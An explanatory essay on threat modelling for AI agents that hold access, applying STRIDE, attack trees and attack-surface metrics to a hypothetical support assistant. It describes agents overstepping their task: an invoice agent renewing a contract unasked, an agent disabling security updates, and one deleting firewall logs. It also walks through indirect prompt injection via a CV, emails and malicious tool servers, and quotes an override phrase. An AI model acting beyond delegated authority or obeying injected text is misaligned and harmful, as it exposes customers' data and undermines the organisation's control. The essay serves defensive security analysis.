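# Threat modelling for AI-induced access risks, and how it extends attack-surface analysis

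## What is an AI-induced access risk?

Organisations now give language models credentials to work in their mail, files and databases. An AI-induced access risk is the risk that such a system gives people access that nobody meant to grant, even when every password, permission and access rule works as the administrators set it up. The term is not standard, and security guidance covers the same problem under headings such as privilege risk, excessive agency and the confused deputy. Most of the concepts needed to analyse it are much older than language models.

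### Threat models, principals and trust boundaries

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation is protecting, who might attack it, how they could do so and what the defenders do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the result was good enough. The team usually draws the system first and lists its assets, which are the things of value that need protection, such as money, passwords and customers' trust. It may also look at the attack surface, the points where an outsider can put data into the system or get data out. Researchers have devised ways to measure the attack surface.

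A principal is a person, program or agent that can hold rights and request actions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. When a system receives a request, it identifies the principal making it and checks that principal's rights, for instance against an access control list, which names everyone who may use a given file. The paper's glossary has an entry for a single principal that several individuals may use. A modern service account, the login under which a program works in its own name, often becomes a shared principal of this kind, because many people send requests through the program and the database records them all under one principal.

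A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives two examples, the line between the public internet and a private network and the line between two processes on one machine. Requests that cross such a line often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it.

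An agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching files or sending email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The model picks a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next step.

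Every tool call has to run under some principal's rights. Some organisations give the agent a service account. Others let it inherit the rights of the person it works for; *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an assistant that can open the documents its employee may open. Some people give the agent their own passwords and session cookies. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the OpenID Foundation relays reports from members of its working group that private equity firms have deployed assistants that log in to mail and document systems with a partner's credentials, so audit logs cannot show whether the partner or the agent acted.

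### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a system for recruiters. The operator instructs the model to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the software then pastes in the candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model does so, the candidate has instructed it without having access to the system. Prompt injection that arrives in content the model reads is called indirect.

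David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent that attack completely with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database so that the engine can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token from it. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C grants that this makes attacks harder, but doubts that it will ever stop them altogether. That is a judgement about how the models work, not a measured result, but it is a reason to plan for injections that succeed.

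The harm from a successful injection depends on what the model can access. Security researchers had a name for this danger long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate rights on their behalf, when they lack those rights themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

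Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let the output overwrite the billing information.

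Every check in this story worked as configured. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system received the write request from the compiler. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them all inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to put their output there. Blocking the billing file by name doesn't help either, since SYSX holds other sensitive files and will hold more. The programmers wrote correct code, which became wrong when somebody later added the licence.

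Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. He proposes using capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler that file as the place to write debugging output.

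An agent with a service account is in much the same position as the compiler, but Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to it. The compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could tie each to the proper authority. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email in the same text, and together they determine its next action. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

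### Technical permission and delegated authority

In the Tymshare case, the user lacked a right and used the compiler's instead. An agent can also misuse rights it was properly given, by using them for something outside its task. A principal's technical permission is whatever the access controls let it do, while its delegated authority is limited to what its task covers, which is often less. Older vocabulary tends not to distinguish the two. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, for example, defines authorising a principal as granting it access to certain information, without specifying what the access is for.

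OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment rules may well permit both the vendor and the amount. But signing a contract has legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to renew the subscription.

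OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and conventional software doing the same job. The employee recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone senior. The conventional software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. In the first two cases, a person's judgement or a fixed list of steps prevented the payment even though the permission allowed it. This is probably one reason organisations could tolerate permissions much wider than the job required.

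Delegated authority is harder to inspect than permission. An administrator can read permissions off a configuration page, but to learn whether an agent may renew a subscription, someone has to work out what the organisation meant by "process the invoices", and often nobody wrote that down. Attackers can exploit this gap between permission and authority. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that an adversary who manipulates an agent's inputs can cause an action that the permissions formally allow but that violates what the organisation wanted.

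### A working definition

As a working definition, AI-induced access risk is the risk that adding an AI component lets a person or the component itself read data or cause effects that nobody authorised and that would not be possible without the component.

Both conditions in the definition are needed. A billing clerk who asks an assistant for a record she may already open gains convenience but no access. The baseline for what was possible before is the same organisation without the AI component, where each person has only their own access rights. Suppose someone left a salary file on a drive open to all staff, and nobody noticed until an assistant's search turned it up. Read strictly, the definition excludes this case because any employee could already have opened the file, even though the assistant made it far more likely that one would. This exclusion is a little uncomfortable, but an analyst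 can check the strict reading against the access rules.

The risk takes three forms. In one, an outsider steers the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The sender needs no account or stolen password.

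In another type of AI-induced access risk, a user gets more access through an agent than their own rights allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that has write access across the file system of every company device so that it can install software patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The user need not be malicious. A calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings may disclose a colleague's appointments when someone asks an ordinary question about a free hour.

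The deputy can also be another agent downstream. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission passes a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as an authorised instruction. *EAIR* (2026) tests such a setup, in which an employee assistant can search only a public directory, but a specialist agent behind it can look up the full record.

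In the remaining form, the agent oversteps on its own, without an attacker or an over-curious user, like the invoice agent. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they cause reboots. Agents have also overstepped in real cases.

These forms only partly fit existing official categories. NIST separates attacks that use adversarial data, such as indirect prompt injection, from harm done by uncompromised models, and lists planted backdoors as a further category. It has no category for an employee who gets more out of an assistant than they should, perhaps because the model doesn't have to malfunction for this to happen. It can happen whenever an agent follows instructions and has an account with broad access.

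### The support assistant

For example, a company might run a support assistant that reads an inbox anyone can write to, searches internal documents, looks up customer records and sends email. The assistant also answers employees' questions directly. All employees are allowed to search the documents, but only billing staff are allowed to open the records. The assistant's service account can do both, because some support questions require a document and others require a record.

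| Principal | Search internal documents | Open customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No | No |
| Employee outside billing | Yes | No |
| Billing employee | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant's service account | Yes | Yes |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar system, an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. Their scenario begins with a compromised third-party component and relies on stale authorisation decisions. The support assistant, however, opens three new access paths into the company even when every control is working. An access path is a chain from a source of influence, through an agent and its rights, to a disclosure or a change.

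In one attack path, an outsider emails the inbox an instruction to find a document, such as next year's price list, and send it to a certain address. If the injection succeeds, the assistant searches the documents under its service account and emails what it finds. The assistant is authorised to search the documents and send mail, so both systems accept its requests.

A second path runs from an outsider's text through the customer records to outgoing mail. The steps are the same, but the outsider asks for another customer's details, which harms customers who had no part in the exchange. Outsiders have always been able to write to a human support worker and talk her into something similar, but she might find the request odd and refuse, and she could not have opened the record unless she worked in billing.

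In the third, an employee outside billing asks the assistant about a customer. The assistant looks the customer up in the records under its own account, and its reply contains information the records system would have refused to show the employee. This involves no outsider, injection or outgoing mail. By contrast, an employee who asks the assistant for an internal document gains no new access, because all employees may search those documents.

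Even with no one steering it, the assistant could also take either of the routes that end in outgoing mail. For example, it might attach an internal document to a reply because the document answers the customer's question. It would use the same access rights as it would if someone were steering it.

A reviewer who checked the assistant's permissions one at a time would find a reason for each. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions that look harmless individually can combine into a risk that such a review does not capture. OpenAI's guide describes the combination present in both mail paths, which is access to sensitive data together with the ability to send externally. The guide also uses "reachable surface" for what an agent can reach and "blast radius" for the harm still possible after controls are applied.

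No single fix closes all three paths without drawbacks. Removing outgoing mail would stop both disclosures to outsiders but leave the records open to any employee who asks. If the assistant took on the rights of whichever employee was asking, as the personal assistant in *Overlaying Governance* does, the employee outside billing would get no records, but a stranger's message comes with no employee whose rights the assistant could use. David C relays a rule for that situation from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the support assistant could not open documents or records while handling a stranger's email. This would close both mail paths, but the assistant would lose most of what it needs to answer the email.

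## How do classical threat models and attack-surface measures work?

Security engineers had standard methods for finding and measuring weaknesses long before companies gave language models accounts. A team can apply these methods unchanged to the support company and the three access paths its assistant opened. The document path and the customer path both end in mail to an outsider, and the employee path ends in an answer to someone outside billing.

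### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. A team using it starts with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems the team does not control, processes are running programs, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are arrows that show data moving between the other elements. In the support company, outsiders and employees are external entities. The mail server, document search, records system and assistant are processes, and the mailbox, documents and customer records are data stores.

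The team then marks the trust boundaries. One runs between the internet and the mail server, since anyone can send mail. Another runs between employees and the records system, which has to check whether the person asking works in billing. The assistant is harder to place because it runs inside the company under a company account, but the text it reads from the mailbox comes from outside and is no more trustworthy once it arrives. A team that draws only the network boundary will put the assistant on the trusted side.

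Next, the team goes through the diagram element by element with six questions.

| Threat | Question | Example in the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pass for somebody else? | An outsider forges a customer's email address |
| Tampering | Can someone alter data or code without permission? | An intruder edits an internal document |
| Repudiation | Can someone do something and later deny it? | The records log shows only the assistant's account, so an employee denies having asked |
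| Information disclosure | Can someone read what they should not? | A customer receives another customer's details |
| Denial of service | Can someone stop the system working? | An outsider floods the inbox |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone do what their rights do not allow? | An employee outside billing gets a record through the assistant |

Teams ask all six questions about each process, so the support company's four processes alone produce 24 questions. For a data flow or a data store, teams normally ask about tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and also about repudiation if the store holds logs. For an external entity, they ask only about spoofing and repudiation, because they cannot control what happens inside it. The team writes down each threat it finds and decides what to do about it. The type of threat often suggests the remedy, such as authentication against spoofing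 or better logs against repudiation.

The employee path is the easiest of the three to find this way. When the team asks about elevation of privilege at the assistant, it only has to notice that the assistant's account can open records that most of the people who talk to the assistant cannot. The mail paths are easier to miss. The document store blocks anyone without the right to read it, and the outgoing mail may well be encrypted, so each looks sound when the team examines it alone. The disclosure comes from a sequence that runs from the mail server through the mailbox, the assistant and the document search, and back to the mail server. An analyst who already knows that text in an email can steer a language model will record the threat at the assistant. But an analyst can't learn this from the six questions, which is one reason why researchers have since adapted STRIDE for AI systems.

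### Attack trees and attack graphs

In an attack tree, a method that Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, the analyst writes the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it underneath. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an "or" node but all of those below an "and" node. If the analyst estimates what each step would cost the attacker, an "and" node costs the sum of its branches and an "or" node costs as much as its cheapest branch.

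Suppose an outsider's goal is to get next year's price list. They could bribe an employee for $5,000, or phish an employee's password for $300 and get past the second login step for another $1,000. With these made-up costs, the cheapest attack is $1,300. The assistant adds a branch to the tree, because the outsider could email it instructions that it follows, using its rights to search documents and send mail at no cost. Writing an email that works might take $50 worth of attempts, so the cheapest attack now costs $50. An attack tree can represent this path, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

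A network attack graph can cover many goals at once. A program usually builds it from a list of machines, the connections between them and the known vulnerabilities on each machine. Every attack step has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The program links two steps wherever the postconditions of one satisfy the preconditions of the other.

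Howard, Pincus and Wing write out two such chains by hand for a flaw in Windows in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003). The component that displayed web pages could run an attacker's code if a page contained an embedded object longer than 512 bytes. In one chain, the victim visits the attacker's website and the browser passes the page to the component. In the other, the attacker emails the page and the victim only has to preview it. Both chains end at the same programming error, so one patch breaks both. The document path contains no such error, so a program that builds attack graphs from lists of known vulnerabilities would probably leave it out, unless someone added a rule that a language model may act on whatever it reads.

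### Counting opportunities for attack

Howard, Pincus and Wing judge whether a new release of a system is more secure than the last by counting the features that attackers are likely to use. They argue that counting bugs isn't enough, because the count leaves out bugs nobody has found and treats trivial and serious ones alike. A count of security bulletins doesn't reflect how a particular machine is set up.

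They describe these features along three dimensions. Targets and enablers are the processes and data that an attacker wants to control, or uses along the way. Channels and protocols are the means of reaching them, and access rights determine what each principal may do with them. The attack surface grows with more targets, more channels or more generous rights. The general formula is little more than a placeholder:

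SURF = f(targets, enablers, channels, protocols, access rights)

Howard and colleagues deliberately leave f open, because analysts will want to measure different things in different systems.

Their worked example is Michael Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient for Windows, which they extend from 17 features to 20. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open network socket adds 1.0, and a named pipe, which is generally not accessible over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator, so a service with both properties adds 2.1. Applying a checklist for locking the machine down reduced the total from 598.3 to 395.4 on Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000.

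These falls barely test the quotient, because the checklists tell administrators to disable the same kinds of feature that it counts. The Code Red and Nimda worms provide somewhat better support, though Howard and colleagues admit that part of it is anecdotal. NT 4.0 machines with the web server installed were at far greater risk from the worms, and installing it also raised their quotient sharply.

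Howard and colleagues acknowledge that two systems can get similar totals despite having quite different weaknesses, for example if one has many open sockets and no guest accounts and the other has the reverse. They say that summing terms with different units does not "type check". They recommend comparing versions of the same system feature by feature, and warn against comparing Windows with Linux. The total also ignores how features interact, so a socket counts the same whether the service behind it runs as administrator or as an ordinary user.

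Their definition of a vulnerability raises a different difficulty for the support company. They model the system once as it actually behaves and once as its designers intended, and take the difference:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Beh is the set of all action sequences a system can carry out. An attack must include at least one action that departs from the intended behaviour. If an analyst defines intended behaviour by the configured permissions, the support company has no vulnerability, because the assistant does nothing that its account disallows. If the analyst defines it by the assistant's delegated authority, mailing a price list to a stranger counts as a departure, but someone must specify that authority precisely enough to compare the assistant's behaviour with it.

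### Entry points, exit points and the triple

Manadhata and Wing turned the idea into a more systematic measure, which they set out in 2011. They start from the observation that many attacks work by sending data into a system, as in a buffer overflow, while others work because the system sends data out. Either way, the attacker connects through the system's channels, invokes its methods (the functions that make up the program) and sends or receives data items. The measure therefore covers three sets:

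- M contains the entry points, which are methods that receive data from the system's environment, and the exit points, which are methods that send data to it. The environment includes users, other systems and stored data.
- C contains the channels, such as network sockets.
- I contains the untrusted data items. These are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. An attacker can leave something in a file for the system to read later.

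Entry and exit points can be direct or indirect. Suppose a web form's method receives a name from a visitor and passes it to a lookup method. The form's method is a direct entry point, and the lookup method is an indirect one because the visitor's data reaches it through the form. If the result returns to the visitor through the form's method, the lookup method is also an indirect exit point. Such chains can be any length, so the measure follows data into a program's interior.

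Each member of a set contributes its damage potential d divided by the effort e that an attacker needs to use it. The attack surface is the triple of the three sums:

⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m) over M, Σ d(c)/e(c) over C, Σ d(i)/e(i) over I ⟩

Tamimi and Lee (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how damage potential and effort are given values. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, while the damage potential of a channel or data item depends on its type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. A method that runs as administrator and that anyone can call therefore has a high ratio of damage potential to effort. The analyst still has to choose the numbers. Keeping separate sums for methods, channels and data items at least avoids adding unlike things, such as sockets and files.

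### Does a smaller surface mean better security?

Antivirus software opens files and network connections, often with high privileges, so it adds entry points. Uninstalling it shrinks the attack surface but usually makes the computer less safe. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) report this objection to attack-surface measures in *A Survey on Security Metrics* and credit it to Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*. Nayak and colleagues also point out that attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities. They add that practical experience suggests existing security metrics correlate only weakly with vulnerabilities and attacks.

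Their alternative is to measure the part of the surface that attackers have used. UMD's *Empirical Models for Vulnerability Exploits* (2014), a progress report on the same research, describes it as the attack surface "actually exercised in real-world attacks". This part may be small partly because exploits can be scarce and expensive. Dumitraș (2014), one of Nayak's co-authors, mentions that in 2013 the creator of the criminal toolkit Blackhole advertised a $100,000 budget to buy exploits for flaws that vendors did not yet know about.

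Pendleton and colleagues accept that the exercised surface is useful for analysing past incidents, but doubt that it suits prediction, because attackers may target parts of a system they have so far ignored. This limitation is severe for new systems such as the support assistant, whose exercised surface is zero on its first day because nobody has attacked it yet.

The inventories behind these measures are also incomplete. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, examined 1,444 published reports of vulnerabilities and weaknesses, noting each attack's entry point, target and mechanism. They found 254 attack-surface components that earlier literature had not listed. For source code, earlier work covered only 6.7% of the components they identified. Researchers also use the term inconsistently. Theisen, Munaiah and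 Williams, in *Attack Surface Definitions*, found that 71% of the papers they reviewed neither defined "attack surface" nor cited a definition.

Moshtari and colleagues read the earlier studies as showing that applications with smaller attack surfaces are less vulnerable. That is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation that Nayak and colleagues report, unless the measure works for only some comparisons. It probably works best for comparing versions of one system in the same environment, as Howard and colleagues recommended.

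### Can a right ever leak?

Access-control theorists had been working on an older question that requires no weights. They asked whether a particular principal could ever acquire a particular right, given the rights everyone holds now and the rules for passing them on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman call this the safety problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

Access rights can be represented as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the matrix, such as by entering or deleting a right or creating a subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file enter "read" for a colleague. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it.

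Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, which emulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside a protection system. Subjects represent the squares of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on them, and commands represent the machine's moves. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine halts. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will halt, none can decide for every protection system whether a right will leak.

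The safety question becomes decidable if each command may make only one change to the matrix, but Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that it stays undecidable in monotonic systems, where commands can add things but never remove them. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. A proof about how hard the single-change case is wrongly assumed that such systems behave monotonically, and they supply a corrected proof. The other error was in a step from one version of the safety question to another. The undecidability result survives, but the errors led them to ask whether the paper's notion of safety is meaningful at all.

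The result covers all possible systems, but an administrator is concerned with only one. In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model, a specific system in which security can be decided in time linear in the system's size. The model represents subjects and objects as points in a graph, and rights as labelled arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and one with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. Subjects can also create new points and drop rights.

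When every point is a subject, Ann can acquire the right to read a file if somebody already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects Ann to that person, whichever way the arrows point. A graph search can check this in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. Graphs that include passive objects such as files need a more complicated condition, but checking it still takes linear time.

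### The support company before and after the assistant

To compute Manadhata and Wing's triple for the support company, we treat all its software as the system and both outsiders and employees as users in its environment. The weights are illustrative. Damage potential is 4 for a method or data item that gives access to customer records, and 2 for all other methods and data items and for every channel. Effort is 1 if anyone can use the method, channel or data item, 2 if only employees can, and 4 if only billing staff can.

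| Method | Damage ÷ effort | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive mail | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Send mail | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Search documents | 2 ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open customer record | 4 ÷ 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant reads an email | 4 ÷ 1 | – | 4 |
| Assistant answers an employee | 4 ÷ 2 | – | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 11 |

The channels are the internet mail connection, which contributes 2, and the staff network, which contributes 1. The untrusted data items are the mailbox (2), the documents (1) and the customer records (1). If employees talk to the assistant over the staff network and it stores nothing new, neither total changes, and the triple goes from ⟨5, 3, 4⟩ to ⟨11, 3, 4⟩.

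The sum for methods more than doubles, but the rise might reflect only the addition of two privileged methods. Closing a path and checking whether the triple changes would test this. If the company stops the assistant from sending mail, the document path and the customer path both disappear, but the triple stays at ⟨11, 3, 4⟩ because staff still send mail and the method is still in the set.

Counting indirect entry and exit points does not fix the measure here. When the assistant runs, an outsider's text passes from the mailbox through the assistant into the document search and the records system, so the methods of both become indirect entry points for outsiders. The methods also become indirect exit points, because their results can leave through outgoing mail. The definitions cover both mail paths correctly, but these methods were already direct entry and exit points because employees type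 in queries and read the results. M is a set, so a method that qualifies in a new way adds nothing to the sum.

An analyst could measure the outsider's surface separately, much as Howard and colleagues propose separate local and remote attack surfaces. Without the assistant, outsiders can reach the method that receives mail (2) and get data from the one that sends it (1), for a total of 3. A support worker might read an outsider's email and type its contents into a search, but people are part of the environment in this model, so that does not create an indirect entry point. With the assistant, an outsider's text can reach every method in the table except the one that answers employees. The outsider needs no access rights for any of them, so the effort is 1 for each, and the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 14.

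This version does reflect the new reach. However, if the company stops the assistant from sending mail, the total falls only to 13, even though an outsider can no longer get documents or records sent out by mail. The search and records methods still count in full because they still receive the outsider's text. A sum over methods does not show which ones an attacker can use one after another.

The measure works slightly better for the employee path. The assistant's answering method has a damage potential of 4 because its account can open records, and an effort of only 2 because any employee can use it. If the company changes the assistant so that it answers with the rights of whoever is asking, the ratio becomes 2 ÷ 2 for most employees and 4 ÷ 4 for billing staff. Both equal 1, so the sum for methods falls from 11 to 10. The sum is right to fall, but the triple doesn't show that a disclosure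 has become impossible.

The objection about antivirus software also applies. If the company installs a filter that scans incoming email for injected instructions, the filter becomes a new entry point because it reads text from outsiders. This entry point is worth 2 ÷ 1, so the triple rises to ⟨13, 3, 4⟩.

Tamimi and Lee's measure, designed for power grids and other systems that control physical equipment, comes closer. They object that Manadhata and Wing's measure covers methods within a single software platform and leaves out how an attack on one process spreads to others. They calculate the impact of attacking a process by summing over all the data its privileges let it reach, so the assistant's score would count every document and customer record. They multiply this by an exposure score, which is the number of the process's methods divided by one plus the number of protections in place.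 The five protections they count include randomised memory addresses and signed code. The company could cut the assistant's exposure score to a sixth by turning on all five, but this would not make the assistant any harder to steer by email.

Jaskolka (2020), in *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems*, criticizes attack-surface metrics more generally for rating whole systems rather than individual vulnerabilities. The paper builds on a method that lists every sequence in which components can influence each other and flags those the designers did not intend. This method would suit a hidden link between two machines, but it wouldn't flag the customer path, because the assistant is supposed to read an email, open a record and send a reply. The sequence of components is the same whether a customer asks about his own bill or an outsider asks for someone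 else's.

An analyst who applies the rights-leakage theory literally will find no problem, because none of the three paths adds a new right to the matrix. An employee outside billing gets information from customer records through the assistant, but she has no right to open those records before or after she asks. The analyst could draw a "take" arrow from her to the assistant, on the grounds that she can use its rights for her own ends, and the graph search would then report the leak. But in deciding to draw the arrow, the analyst would already have identified the leak.

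Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder extended the take-grant model in 1979 with rules for information flow. Under one of these rules, if a program can read the customer records and write to someone's inbox, that person can in effect read the records. All three paths follow from this rule, but so do many others. For example, a billing clerk can also read the records and send mail, so outsiders can in effect read the records even before the assistant is added. The rules cover everything that could happen if every principal cooperated.

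To get a useful answer, the analyst has to leave out the information that trusted principals might pass on. If the company trusts its employees not to leak what they may read, but does not trust the assistant, the answer for all three paths is "no" before the assistant is added and "yes" afterwards. If the company then stops the assistant from sending mail, the answers go back to "no" for outsiders and stay "yes" for the employee. This result is correct, and no version of the sum could show it. The analysis still cannot distinguish a customer who receives his own balance from one who receives a stranger's, since both involve the same records and the same outgoing mail. It also gives the same "yes" whether the assistant obeys one injected email in a thousand or all of them.

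## Which classical assumptions fail when an AI agent holds access?

Classical methods can miss a path through an AI agent because they rely on assumptions about software that do not hold for agents. NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security first asked which threats are unique to agents compared with traditional software. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, count more than 80 substantive comments in reply. Together with OpenAI's guide, the comments from the OpenID Foundation and Perplexity, a company that runs search and browsing agents, point to four such assumptions behind STRIDE, attack graphs and attack-surface measures.

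### Data is not executed as instructions

An analyst diagramming the flow of an email into a mailbox can normally treat the email as inert. It does nothing until a program interprets it, and only some programs interpret data as commands. The analyst can find the places where data could be interpreted this way, such as where a web form feeds a database, and check that the developers have kept commands and data separate there.

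The separation between instructions and data was never perfect. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Perplexity's response, traces the difficulty to the basic design of computers, which keep both in the same memory. Desktop systems trust installed programs and protect them from data that arrives over the internet. Phones have to run apps from unknown developers, so they confine each app to a sandbox and use permissions to limit what it can reach.

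Ordinary text functions as code in an agent because it influences which tools the model calls. Text that the agent retrieves or writes at one step can become the prompt for the next, so what the agent does depends on content that nobody has seen in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no binary distinction between code and data at this level.

Internal documents and customer records can therefore carry instructions to the support assistant, just as emails can. Suppose an employee pastes a customer's complaint into an internal document. Months later, the assistant's search returns the document, and the assistant follows an instruction in the complaint. An analyst might well overlook this kind of attack by an outsider because the data-flow diagram shows the document store inside the company.

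Even a tool's description can carry instructions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each server describes its tools and the model reads the descriptions to decide how to use them. The OpenID Foundation warns that a server offering something as harmless as a random fact of the day may behave well at first and later start manipulating the agent. It cites proof-of-concept attacks in which the security company Invariant Labs used malicious servers to take login keys and configuration files from two desktop AI applications.

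### The paths through a program can be listed in advance

Developers of conventional software write down the steps it will take. An analyst can therefore work out which steps may follow which, and an attack-graph generator can link each step to the next. Testers also rely on these written steps to check that they have covered the main paths.

An agent assembles its steps while it runs. Li and colleagues add that its logic is less predictable and more opaque than that of conventional software. They argue that this makes it harder to work out which states the system can reach, to list the behaviours it should avoid, or to prove that it is safe.

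The support assistant has only four tools. If it can call any of them at any step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five calls. Adding a calendar raises this to 5⁵ = 3,125. These counts ignore what the assistant searches for and whom it writes to.

The analyst can still make a useful list by ignoring the order of the calls. The assistant takes in text from four sources (emails, documents, records and employees' questions) and sends text to two destinations (outgoing mail and its answers to employees). The eight combinations fit on one page. However, like the take-grant model's rules for information flow, the list mixes dangerous combinations with ordinary work.

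Even a list like this is of little use to the analyst if one tool is very general. An agent that can run code can do almost anything its account allows, so the entry "run code" covers a huge number of actions. Li and colleagues observe that agents often need such broad capabilities to be useful. When several agents work together, they may pass information through shared files or memory, so one agent can trigger another's action without a clear chain of authorisation.

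### A permitted action is an authorised one

This assumption lets an analyst infer an organisation's policy from its settings. If the access rules permit an action, the analyst can ignore it and look for ways around the rules. But OpenAI's guide states that "a runtime credential is not task authority". The rules can permit an action that is outside an agent's task, as when the invoice agent tried to renew a subscription.

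The assumption was never quite true of people either. Li and colleagues note that desktop systems give human users enough privilege to do serious damage. Organisations have generally tolerated this because most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people work fairly slowly. An agent can use the same privileges much faster, and the prospect of losing a job can't deter it.

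Web browsers also depend on human judgement. The same-origin policy isolates websites from one another, and when information crosses between sites, a person has usually chosen to move it. The designers assumed that this person could assess the risk. An agent that operates the browser makes a growing share of those decisions itself.

The same assumption affects what organisations count as a security incident. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definitions in a federal information-security law and in NIST's incident-response guide do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A response team that waits for someone to break an access rule might never open an investigation.

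A newer definition covers part of this gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's policies on task scope or human oversight. These policies may be explicit or implicit, so investigators may have to work out afterwards what they were.

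### A credential identifies one actor

When each login belongs to one person, a log can show who did what. The OpenID Foundation points out that rate limits, session management and the detection of unusual behaviour also rely on each credential belonging to a single actor who behaves consistently.

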